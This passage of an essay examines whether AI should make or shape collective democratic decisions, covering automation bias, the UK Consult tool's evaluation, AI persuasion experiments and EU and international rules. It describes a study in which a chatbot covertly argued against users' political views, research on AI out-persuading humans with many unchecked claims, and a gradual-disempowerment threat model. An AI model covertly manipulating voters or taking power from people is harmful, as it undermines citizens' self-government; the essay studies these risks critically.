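Its authority would then be unconditional in practice. Revel and Pénigaud call this blind deference. They think it would end self-government among equals and damage people's self-respect, which depends partly on seeing themselves as entitled to make claims on others.

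This objection becomes stronger as AI improves. A system that made an obvious mistake every month would keep residents alert, but after ten years of good decisions they might have neither the habit of objecting nor the confidence to do it.

People defer to experts all the time without losing their self-respect. If an engineer finds that a bridge is unsafe, the council closes it, and putting the load limit to a vote would be foolish. But the council can check the engineer's record by looking at whether earlier assessments turned out to be right. No later event will show whether a quieter street was worth the lost trade. If a system had forecast shop takings correctly for ten years, that would be a good reason to trust its forecasts, but it wouldn't show that the system was good at judging how much trade to give up for residents' sleep.

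Perhaps moral questions have right answers too, and a system with superior reasoning could find them. It could then try to persuade the residents by argument. Those who changed their minds would be using their own judgement, so the town could benefit from the system's insight without being bound by it.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that something is lost when AI makes a grave decision about one person, even if a human expert would have reached the same conclusion. Her examples include a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. The person affected deserves what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which is due to everyone as a moral agent. For Susienka, this means that someone must take in what the decision will do to this particular life and accept responsibility for it. AI can't do this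 because it has no self-awareness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

Susienka thinks the people who hand over such decisions also lose something, because they stop exercising their moral judgement. She borrows the idea of "effective responsibility" from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy breaks down when people feel their contribution doesn't matter.

Many human decisions fall short of this ideal. An official who spends two minutes on a file hardly takes in what a refusal will mean. A right to a human decision therefore makes respect possible but doesn't guarantee it, and some people may have good reason to give up that right. Susienka accepts that someone who has suffered from biased officials might prefer an AI, and she wants the public to debate where the right should apply.

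The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whom Susienka cites as an advocate of a right to a human decision, comes closer to opposing one. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Huq examined the possible moral justifications for such a right, including accuracy, the chance to take part and receive reasons, and individual treatment, and found none of them adequate. He would instead give people a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. On this view, a council might sometimes have a duty to use software that outperforms its officers.

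Appeals to human reviewers can increase the number of errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge low grades that their children deserved. Suppose a system grades 1,000 students and gets 50 wrong. A hundred students appeal, but only 20 of them were graded wrongly. If the reviewers correct 15 of those grades and mistakenly raise 30 of the other 80, there are now 65 wrong grades. Huq therefore wants reviewers to examine how well the whole system performs, as well as individual cases.

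This is persuasive where a decision has a correct answer that someone can check. But it doesn't fully answer Susienka's complaint, which isn't about errors. A council could respect both concerns by letting software assess applications for disabled parking bays, testing its accuracy regularly, and having an officer meet anyone the software proposes to refuse. The officer would need the power to change the outcome for the meeting to be more than a formality.

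### What if there is no right answer?

The vote on the main street is a choice between things the town values, not a verdict on any one resident. This causes trouble for Sætra's division of labour, in which people set goals and software finds the means. Nearly everyone wants safety, trade, quiet and easy access, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for another. The software has no definite goal until somebody settles those trade-offs, and once they are settled in detail, only calculation is left. Residents may also discover what they are willing to give up only when they see a particular plan, so they can't always finish setting the goals before work on the means begins.

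The philosopher Daniel Innerarity asks whether popular sovereignty and general automation are compatible. *Let Siri or Alexa vote for us?* suggests that people can't fully control automated processes but should design the framework and values within which those processes develop. This resembles Sætra's division and has the same difficulty if people's values are still changing.

Some theorists conclude that politics requires a kind of judgement that machines can't make. Decision software works best when its goals are clear and stable and when similar cases recur often enough to learn from. Traffic light timing meets both conditions. Abortion law doesn't meet the first, because people disagree about what the problem is, and a financial crisis may not meet the second, because no earlier crisis was quite like it.

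*Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's work to explain what is special about hard choices. Suppose you can become an accountant, which offers security, or a musician, which offers artistic pleasure, and neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would make accountancy the better choice, but it may not. Chang describes such options as "on a par". No further analysis will reveal the right one, so you have to commit to being a certain kind of person.

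The town can use the same test. If residents can't decide between a quiet street and a busy one, and a slightly better bus service wouldn't settle the matter for them, the options may be on a par. An AI could still pick one, as Kozlovski admits. But if neither option is better, greater accuracy gives an AI no special claim to choose, and the people who will live with the result have a strong claim to make that choice.

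The public case differs from the personal one, though, because a majority that chooses quiet also commits the shopkeepers, while a woman who chooses music commits only herself. Kozlovski's argument explains why a superior calculator has no special authority over a hard choice, but we still need the arguments about fairness and equal control to explain why the majority may choose for everyone else.

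### Which objections would survive a better AI?

Suppose a future system were more accurate than any council, could explain its decisions, and reliably pursued the aims people intended.

| Objection to binding decisions by AI | Would it survive? |
|---|---|
| The system makes mistakes or is biased | Mostly not |
| People can't understand or check its decisions | Not if its explanations are accurate and outsiders can test them |
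| Citizens don't control it equally | Yes, as long as some people run it for the rest |
| Nobody answers for the result | Yes, unless people adopt the decision as their own |
| People will defer to it blindly | Yes, and it becomes stronger |
| It can't give recognition respect | Yes, for grave decisions about individuals |
| Some choices have no right answer | Yes, because accuracy can't settle them |

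Objections based on AI's incompetence are quickly becoming outdated. When Lazar and Manuali reviewed the field in mid-2024, they complained that language models invented things and handled long documents badly. Models have improved greatly since then, and a permanent limit should not rest on faults that engineers are fixing. Some weaknesses persist, such as GPT-5's failure to predict how interviewed people would resolve dilemmas, but these may disappear too.

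Explanations need more caution, because a system could give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with how it reached its decision. Revel and Pénigaud concede that people do this too. If researchers could show that a system's stated reasons were its actual ones, that system would meet the publicity requirement better than many politicians do.

Even an aligned AI system can't follow the town's values on the main street while residents still disagree about which of those values should give way. It could follow the result of a fair procedure for settling the disagreement, but then the decision would come from that procedure.

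An instrumentalist could accept every surviving objection and still think that better results outweigh them. That case would be strongest for a policy that saved thousands of lives. But a system that found such a policy would need the power to impose it only if people heard good reasons for it and still refused. People sometimes will refuse, and the resulting harm is a real drawback of leaving the final judgement with them.

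People will sometimes vote badly when an AI system would have chosen better. This would be hard to accept if we could identify those cases in advance. But both sides of a political dispute tend to think they can, so a general power to overrule the public seems more dangerous than the occasional bad vote.

### Where should the boundary lie?

Kozlovski rejects dividing decisions so that AI makes the minor ones and people make the major ones, because AI already trades stocks and drives cars, where the stakes are high. Lives also depend on traffic lights, which Sætra suggests AI could run more efficiently. People have little reason to decide each light change collectively, because almost everyone wants fewer crashes and shorter waits, and engineers can measure both.

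Now suppose the council has to name a new square, and one suggestion is to name it after a general whom some residents admire and others despise. The sign costs little and the council could replace it next year, but residents would have good reason to object if software chose the name. So when judging whether people should decide, conflict over values is a better guide than how much is at stake.

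The more harm a mistake could do, the more testing a system needs before anyone relies on it. Reversibility protects people from conflicts they didn't foresee. For example, new traffic-light timings might speed up the main road by sending more cars past a school. Once parents object, the timings are no longer a purely technical matter, and the council should be able to take the decision back.

Lazar and Manuali draw the boundary between the formal and informal public spheres. They want to keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions but use them to improve the open discussion around those decisions. Models could translate or simplify official documents, help people find information, moderate online debate, and reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism. They also see a place for experiments in online deliberation, provided nobody treats the results as settling a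 dispute.

This is a useful default for people who build such tools, but the sphere a tool belongs to doesn't always show how risky it is. A government department that summarises consultation responses is part of the formal sphere, and Lazar and Manuali would welcome AI summaries there if they were good enough. Software that orders every resident's news feed belongs to the informal sphere, and nobody in the town authorised it, but it could influence the vote on the street more than a summary that one officer reads. AI should not make binding choices between contested values in either sphere, and influence on a whole public needs scrutiny even when it isn't binding.

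### May people vote to hand a decision over?

If citizens govern themselves, perhaps they are entitled to let an AI decide. Elected bodies already delegate technical matters to independent agencies, and it would be odd to defend people's right to decide by overruling their decision to delegate. An open vote to delegate is better than what Sætra calls "AI creep", in which AI gradually takes over more of government without the public choosing it.

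But a majority can't give away everything, because those who vote against the handover still have a claim to an equal share of control, and so do people too young to vote. If the town gave a system permanent authority over its streets, today's majority would deny future residents the power it had just used. People who lose a democratic vote can accept the decision more easily partly because they can try to reverse it.

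A vote to delegate is therefore easier to defend if it covers a defined task, sets goals that people have debated, expires unless voters renew it, and gives the system no power over basic rights. Sætra sets similar conditions, including control and backup. In a later Pondering AI interview, *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra says that every society mixes technocracy with democracy but warns against going "all out".

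The right to take a power back is also of little use if nobody remembers how to exercise that power. Suppose the town lets a system raise and lower the bollards on the main street, with instructions to let ambulances through and keep noise down after ten at night. Residents can change those instructions at the next vote, but in the meantime the council needs staff who can operate the bollards by hand, and who do so often enough to notice when the system is doing it badly.

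## Is a human decision at the end enough?

Suppose the council keeps the final vote on the main street. An AI tool sorts 2,000 comments into ten themes and recommends weekend closure. A planning officer confirms that the analysis looks sound, the councillors read a one-page summary, and the motion passes in four minutes. The councillors made the decision and will answer for it at the next election, but the tool's themes and recommendation may have largely determined the result before the meeting began.

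### How a tool can steer the person who decides

A councillor who relies on a summary can't consider what it leaves out, such as the steep path from the car park, however carefully she reads. The summary's emphasis can also affect her decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score led them to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without realising it. A summary that opens with shop takings could similarly lead a councillor to give them more weight.

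When software recommends an option, people can anchor on it, meaning they treat it as a starting point and adjust too little. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without a language model's advice, giving 736 pairs of answers. The advice raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. But when physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they resisted the bad advice 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation and only 35% of the time if it had one.

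The physicians judged whether a citation supported the advice, so some may have seen support because the advice had already convinced them. Even so, the result complicates the case for linking every claim in a summary to residents' comments. A councillor can use the links to check a claim, but their presence may also make her feel that checking is unnecessary.

Reviewers may also approve output by habit. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but adds that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't.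 Five of the nine gave paid online participants tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. A planning officer who knows the street may therefore be less prone to it than a temporary reviewer with thousands of comments to read.

Officials can also use a tool to defend a choice they have already made. Revel and Pénigaud warn that leaders could exploit pictures of public opinion to rationalise their platforms after the fact. The seven ballots about the main street would make this easy, because different counting rules picked different winners. A mayor could try each rule and publish the result she agrees with, or rerun a language model until it wrote a summary she liked. Residents would believe she had followed their views, though the decision was mostly hers.

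### What do officials check when they use Consult?

The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Its tool Consult had a waiting list in July 2026, and the government plans to offer it to all departments in 2027, according to the sign-up page *Consult* (2026).

Consult first produces a long list of themes, which the policy team can edit. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes, and officials see the totals on a dashboard where they can also read the responses. DSIT, the department responsible for the tool, says in *Consult* that one step rewrites themes to remove language that takes a side. For example, "Closure would trap disabled residents at home" might become "effects on disabled residents". The software analyses agreement and disagreement separately, but a minister who read only the list of themes wouldn't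 learn what people feared.

The Incubator for AI, the government unit that built Consult, tested it on a consultation about reforming disability benefits. In its *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. Reviewers saw each answer with Consult's themes already ticked and could change them. In the main phase, which covered 70,738 answers, they left the themes unchanged 73% of the time.

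The unit measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the software misses a theme or adds a wrong one:

F1 = 2 × shared themes ÷ (software's themes + reviewer's themes)

If a reviewer ticks "deliveries" and "disabled access" but Consult ticks only "deliveries", the score is 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 0.67. Consult's average score was 0.816. In a separate phase, two people checked each answer, and their average agreement with each other was 0.710. The unit concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

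The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because both reviewers started from the themes Consult had assigned. Suppose two people receive the same 100 answers with themes already ticked, and each changes the themes on a different 20. Each would still agree with the software on 80 answers but with the other person on only 60, even if every change was a correction. A fairer test would have people assign themes without seeing Consult's choices.

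The reviewers did make changes, adding 19,047 themes and removing 6,498. The median check took 19 seconds, but many answers were only a sentence or two long, and reviewers spent more time on longer ones. The software performed about equally well on answers from people with and without disabilities, which matters in a consultation about disability benefits.

Results from a related campaign website are harder to interpret. When two people checked each answer, Consult scored only about 0.46 against one and 0.42 against the other, and the two reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored about 0.86. The jump might be due to better themes, or to reviewers being more willing to accept what they saw.

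An error would usually change little among common themes. Correcting Consult's work moved a theme by half a place in the rankings on average, and only four of 140 themes moved more than two places. The *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026), on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, also found nearly identical rankings and an F1 score of 0.76. A minister who wants to know the three most common concerns can probably rely on the tool.

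The ranking test on disability benefits did not cover rare concerns. It left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, since small changes can move such themes a long way in the ranking. In a consultation with 100 responses, a concern raised only by the three residents who need to park near the pharmacy would fall below that threshold. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of answers, or about 3,200, as making a point that none of the listed themes covered. The unit found this reassuring because no common theme seemed to be missing, but those answers could include a serious harm to a few people, which would have no separate entry on the dashboard.

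Checks in live use can cover much less than those in an evaluation. On the water review, experts had 22 hours to check Consult's sorting of more than 50,000 responses. If that was their total working time, at 19 seconds each they could have checked about 4,200 responses, or 8%. A sample that size can show how often the software makes mistakes, but it leaves most responses unread. According to Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025), the review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. A missing theme could have hidden an objection to that decision, though one misfiled comment would hardly have changed it.

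Officials who trust the tool may also check its output less carefully. Think Digital Partners' *Scottish Government debuts AI in public consultations* (2025) reported that, after the Scottish trial, some officials said Consult "takes away the bias" of individual analysts. Consult applies one approach to every response, but that approach can be biased too, and officials who think the tool removes bias have less reason to look for it.

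### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Green examined 41 such policies, including laws and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that officials be able to overrule it, and others call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

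An agency can satisfy the first kind of rule with a reviewer who approves everything. Officials who do overrule software often make the result worse. Judges in several parts of the United States rejected recommendations to release defendants so often that detention rates rose, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, although policymakers hope they will make oversight meaningful. Oversight is also difficult because staff must spot mistakes in software that their agency adopted for predicting better than they do.

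Green's more important argument is that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so the court needed to ask whether COMPAS was good enough to do that, and having a judge make the final decision made this question easier to avoid.

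Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers deserved some blame, but they hadn't chosen the system.

Most of Green's evidence concerns predictive software older than today's language models, and some of it supports human oversight. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of an algorithm's errors, and the physicians in the later study did better with advice than without it. So human oversight can work, but an agency should have to show that it does. Green proposes that agencies publish a written case for each high-stakes algorithm, including evidence that the planned oversight is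 effective, and get public approval before using it. This would put responsibility on the leaders who choose the system. But a department could undermine the process by using the same tool to summarise the public's comments on whether to adopt it.

### What does AI persuasion mean for people who keep the vote?

If the town holds a referendum, residents have the final say, but a persuasive AI could influence how they vote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In conversations about British policy, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to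 humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

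If an AI gives a voter false reasons faster than she can check them, she still casts the vote but has less control over her choice. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring when a vote is a year away, but less so when it is the next day.

Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reported that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed their voting intention after talking to a partisan chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok the least, so how much a voter is swayed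 could depend on which chatbot they use.

In all these experiments, people agreed to talk. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler approach with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, while others used an ordinary chatbot. Some of the second group then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21.

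Covert persuasion through everyday chatbots therefore looks like a small threat to most votes. If it moved 100 of 10,000 voters from one side to the other, the margin would change by 200 votes, enough to decide only a close contest. The chatbot in the experiment pushed people in both directions because it argued against whatever each person believed, but a company with a political aim could push everyone the same way.

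The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds that if AI persuasion worked as well outside experiments as inside them, its effects should already be visible, but finds no evidence of them.

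Civic chatbots are an exception, because their purpose is to get people talking about a public decision. If the council asks every resident to discuss the street with a chatbot before voting, whoever controls the chatbot no longer has to win their attention. The 21-point result is then a better guide to the risk than the 1-point result. A chatbot that presents both sides fairly shouldn't have such an effect, but the council would need to test this before inviting the whole town.

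### Could people lose control without anyone taking it?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a longer-term danger in which people lose influence over society through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work and participation. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them content. If AI takes over their work, the government has less reason to listen to them, and voting may not make up for that lost influence.

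Changes in the economy, politics and culture could also reinforce one another. Companies that earn more by replacing workers could use the money to lobby for rules that favour further replacement, and AI-written media could make the change seem normal. In the town, officials might first stop reading comments and then stop drafting options. After ten years, the town might have nobody who could run a consultation without the software, even though each step saved money and passed when evaluated separately.

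On this account, a human signature on each decision might not be enough, but the account is a forecast that depends on several uncertain steps. One objection is that democracies already look after many people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners, who have political influence because they vote. Defenders of the forecast can reply that pensioners live among the workers and officials who keep the system running and who expect to grow old themselves. The disagreement is partly about whether legal rights can protect people once the institutions that enforce those rights no longer depend on those people.

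AI could instead strengthen people's control. Reliable AI advisers could explain a budget to residents, warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise to resist the loss. The advisers would have to serve residents rather than the institutions residents wanted to challenge, and residents would still need the power to act on the advice. A council doesn't need to be certain of the forecast to take a modest precaution, such as keeping some staff in practice at reading comments themselves.

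### How can anyone tell whether a person is really judging?

One test is to record people's views before they see the AI's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes a measure of how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. An officer could assign themes to a sample of comments before seeing the software's choices. If an independent check shows that she was right and the software wrong on 20 comments, and she switched to the software's answer on 12 of them, she gave up a correct judgement in 60% of those cases. Green notes that making a preliminary decision can also improve the final one, so the test itself may lead to better decisions.

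It takes time, however, and doing it for every comment would use up the time saved. Officers might also write careless first answers or defend them out of pride. A vote on closing the street has no correct answer to check against, so councillors could instead write down which plan they favour and what would change their minds. If all nine then switched to the recommended plan and repeated the summary's reasons, residents would have reason to be suspicious, although a good argument could also have persuaded all nine.

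How often people reverse the software's recommendations is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Two officers might each reverse ten recommendations out of 100, one correcting ten mistakes and the other introducing ten. A low rate could mean that staff approve recommendations without checking them, or that the software is excellent. Setting a target would make the rate even less informative, because staff could meet it with pointless changes. The council should therefore have someone independent examine a sample of both reversals and approvals.

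Planted errors test a reviewer's attention more directly. Suppose the council secretly puts 20 comments under the wrong themes and the reviewer catches 12, or 60%. If she also finds 30 real errors, and those are as easy to spot as the planted ones, there were probably about 50 real errors and she missed about 20. The council could also delete a whole theme, such as access to the pharmacy, to test whether anyone notices the kind of omission that is hardest to see in a finished summary.

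But planted errors may be more obvious than real ones, and reviewers who expect them may look for oddities instead of reading for meaning. Someone must also remove every planted error before the council uses the results. The test can show only whether an officer notices mistakes, not whether a councillor has thought about how much trade to give up for quiet.

Review time is a weaker sign of careful thought. If a reviewer approves a ten-page assessment in five seconds, she hasn't read it, but a recorded hour may include time spent on other things. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias as ambiguous. Recorded times are therefore more useful for identifying impossible workloads than for proving careful review. A manager who gives an officer 500 assessments to approve in an eight-hour day leaves her less than a minute for each.

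Authority to refuse is the hardest to judge from documents, because almost any procedure can give the officer the final word on paper. It is more useful to ask what happens to her when she refuses. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval to override an algorithm. This discourages careless overrides, but if accepting the algorithm's recommendation takes one click, it also makes agreement the easier choice. Requiring a short reason either way would be fairer, though staff may soon start pasting in the same sentence. The council could also look at what followed any past refusals. If an officer sent back a faulty summary and was blamed for missing the committee's deadline, she will probably approve the next one.

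## What do laws and public bodies already require?

Even in the European Union, which has unusually detailed rules on AI, the law mostly doesn't require anyone to check an AI tool's summary. An officer who sends back a faulty one would be in a stronger position if it did. Legislators there have regulated automated decisions about individuals and AI used to win votes, but most collective decision tools serve neither purpose. Three tools that the town might use show where the gaps are: one that summarises its consultation, one that writes a consensus statement as the Habermas Machine does, and an agent that votes for a resident.

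### Automated decisions about one person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, if a law authorises it, or if they explicitly consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, they can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

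If software alone refused a resident's application for a disabled parking bay, Article 22 would probably apply. It might still apply if an officer signed the refusal. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. But the ruling wouldn't cover a consultation summary or consensus statement, even if councillors relied on it heavily when deciding to close a street, because that isn't a decision about one resident based on her data.

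The GDPR offers more protection against predicted votes. Article 9 forbids processing data that reveals political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A council that built agents from residents' old comments would need such an exception. A resident who sets up her own agent can consent, which makes the use of her data lawful but doesn't settle whether anyone should count the agent's vote.

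### AI that is meant to influence votes

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Point 8(b) of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

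The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set two conditions for an AI system to fall under point 8(b). The provider must intend the system to influence votes or turnout, and people must be directly exposed to its output. Local referendums count, and it doesn't matter who uses the system or whether it changes anyone's vote.

Under the draft, high-risk systems include chatbots that campaigners use to win voters over to a policy and AI voter advice applications that match people with parties. The high-risk category excludes software that writes slogans for a party to review and systems that a research agency uses only to present information objectively. It also excludes systems that only scan and count ballots, although a counting error could change the result directly.

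Suppose the town holds a referendum on closing its main street. If a shopkeepers' association built a chatbot to argue against closure, the chatbot would be high-risk under point 8(b) even if it persuaded nobody. A summary that changed the result by leaving out the steep path from the car park would fall outside point 8(b), provided its maker meant it only to inform. Intention is a workable test for campaign software, but it misses tools that influence votes by accident.

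Point 8(b) leaves a larger gap because it applies only to elections and referendums. If the council consults residents and then decides for itself, there is no public vote to influence, so point 8(b) wouldn't apply even if the association sent the same chatbot to every resident before the consultation closed. A consensus statement for a citizens' assembly would normally fall outside it for the same reason.

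Courts get more protection than ministers. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* explains that software that only transcribes a hearing is not high-risk, but could become so if it also used AI to summarise or select the key arguments for the judge. Annex III has no equivalent entry for a tool that selects the key arguments for a minister. The difference can be defended because a judge rules on one person's rights and voters can remove a government, but this defence is weaker when a summary of 50,000 responses informs a decision to abolish a regulator.

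An agent that votes on a resident's behalf is hard to classify. It would affect the outcome, but by replacing the voter instead of influencing her, and if it sent its ballot straight to the count, perhaps nobody would be directly exposed to its output. The question is mostly theoretical in public elections, because election laws generally require voters to mark their own ballots or appoint a human proxy, but those laws don't cover online consultations.

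General chatbots are another uncertain case. The draft guidelines exclude those with sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy interprets this to mean that a chatbot without safeguards could count as a voter advice tool. It asks the Commission to state the rule openly and specify which safeguards are enough. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

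### Oversight, registration and labels

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

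These duties take more account of how oversight fails than simply requiring a signature would, but they don't oblige a person to make the decision. The Act comes closest to that for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 will not apply to most consultation tools, because they aren't high-risk.

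Providers can also exempt a system that is on the list. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. The provider must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. The amending law keeps this registration requirement but simplifies it. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) describes registration as crucial for public accountability. A tool that was never on the list has no such record, so residents may find it easier to learn about an exempted campaign tool than about the software that sorted their comments.

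Article 50, on transparency, is more likely to apply to the town's tools. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The council would therefore have to label a model's consensus statement if it published the statement without review. If an officer reviewed the statement first and the council took editorial responsibility, the council could leave the label off, and residents might never learn that a model had generated the text.

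### A treaty on democratic processes

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 5 asks states to take measures to stop AI from undermining democratic institutions and processes. They must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

This comes closer to the purpose of collective decision tools than the EU rules do, and it isn't limited to elections. The convention applies to public authorities and companies acting for them, while states have more freedom in how they deal with other companies. It binds only states that have ratified it and lets them choose the measures, so a state could comply without passing any rule about summaries.

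| Tool | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, point 8(b) | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation | No | No, unless someone designed it to sway a public vote | Yes, if a public body uses it, but without specific duties |
| Writes a consensus statement | No | Only if meant to sway a public vote | The same |
| Votes for a citizen | Doubtful, and she could consent | Unclear | The same |

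### Advice for governments

The OECD's survey of 50 uses of AI in 22 countries, which it carried out with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, sorts them into nine types:

- information development, which means producing and adapting material for the public
- sense-making, which means sorting and summarising what people said
- translation
- transcription
- virtual assistance, mostly by chatbots
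- moderation
- facilitation
- simulation of possible outcomes, such as floods
- participation architecture, meaning platforms designed for constructive discussion

None of the nine tasks consists of making a binding decision or voting on a citizen's behalf. Sense-making was the most common, with 15 cases, followed by virtual assistance with nine and translation with eight, according to Bertelsmann's policy brief summarizing the OECD report. Governments therefore use AI most often for sense-making, which the legal provisions on voting and automated decisions barely address.

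The OECD chapter *What can governments do?* recommends that governments disclose their use of AI, give people a way to seek redress, and keep in-person or low-tech ways to take part. It also recommends spending some of the savings from AI on those alternatives. The chapter cites the Dutch Algorithm Register as an example of openness. Since 2022, the register has provided information about the government's algorithms and guidance on objecting to decisions based on them.

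The OECD also says governments should use AI to give citizens more and better opportunities to participate, not to make predictions instead of consulting them. The Bertelsmann brief lists "synthetic citizens" among the risks. It forecasts that AI agents will soon support officials through whole participation processes, but says that good participation will always need human oversight, accountability and a way to contest outcomes.

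This is sensible advice, but councils don't have to follow it, and it leaves out details that would matter in a dispute. If the summary leaves out the resident who can't walk from the car park, she needs to know who will hear her complaint and whether the council must delay its vote if she is right. The OECD itself lists a lack of practical guidance among the obstacles governments face.

The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. They agreed that people may choose to give up control to AI in limited contexts, but that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability. It must always be possible to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, and AI systems should not have legal personality.

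That would stop a council from telling the bar owner that the system alone was responsible for his losses. But a legal entity can be a company, so the council might blame its supplier instead. The recommendation is also not binding, and it doesn't settle whether the people responsible for a decision must be the ones who made it.

### What AI developers promise

The companies that build the models have also written their own rules. The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said the company would not allow them to be used to manipulate people at scale, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. The models may write general political persuasion, but not messages that exploit information about a particular person or group.

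Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should avoid damaging the structures that support good public discussion, collective decisions and self-government, and should refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately. Legitimacy here depends on how people acquired the power, whether elections or courts can check it, and whether they use it openly. The constitution also calls for extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back. On contested political questions, Claude should by default be even-handed and keep its opinions to itself.

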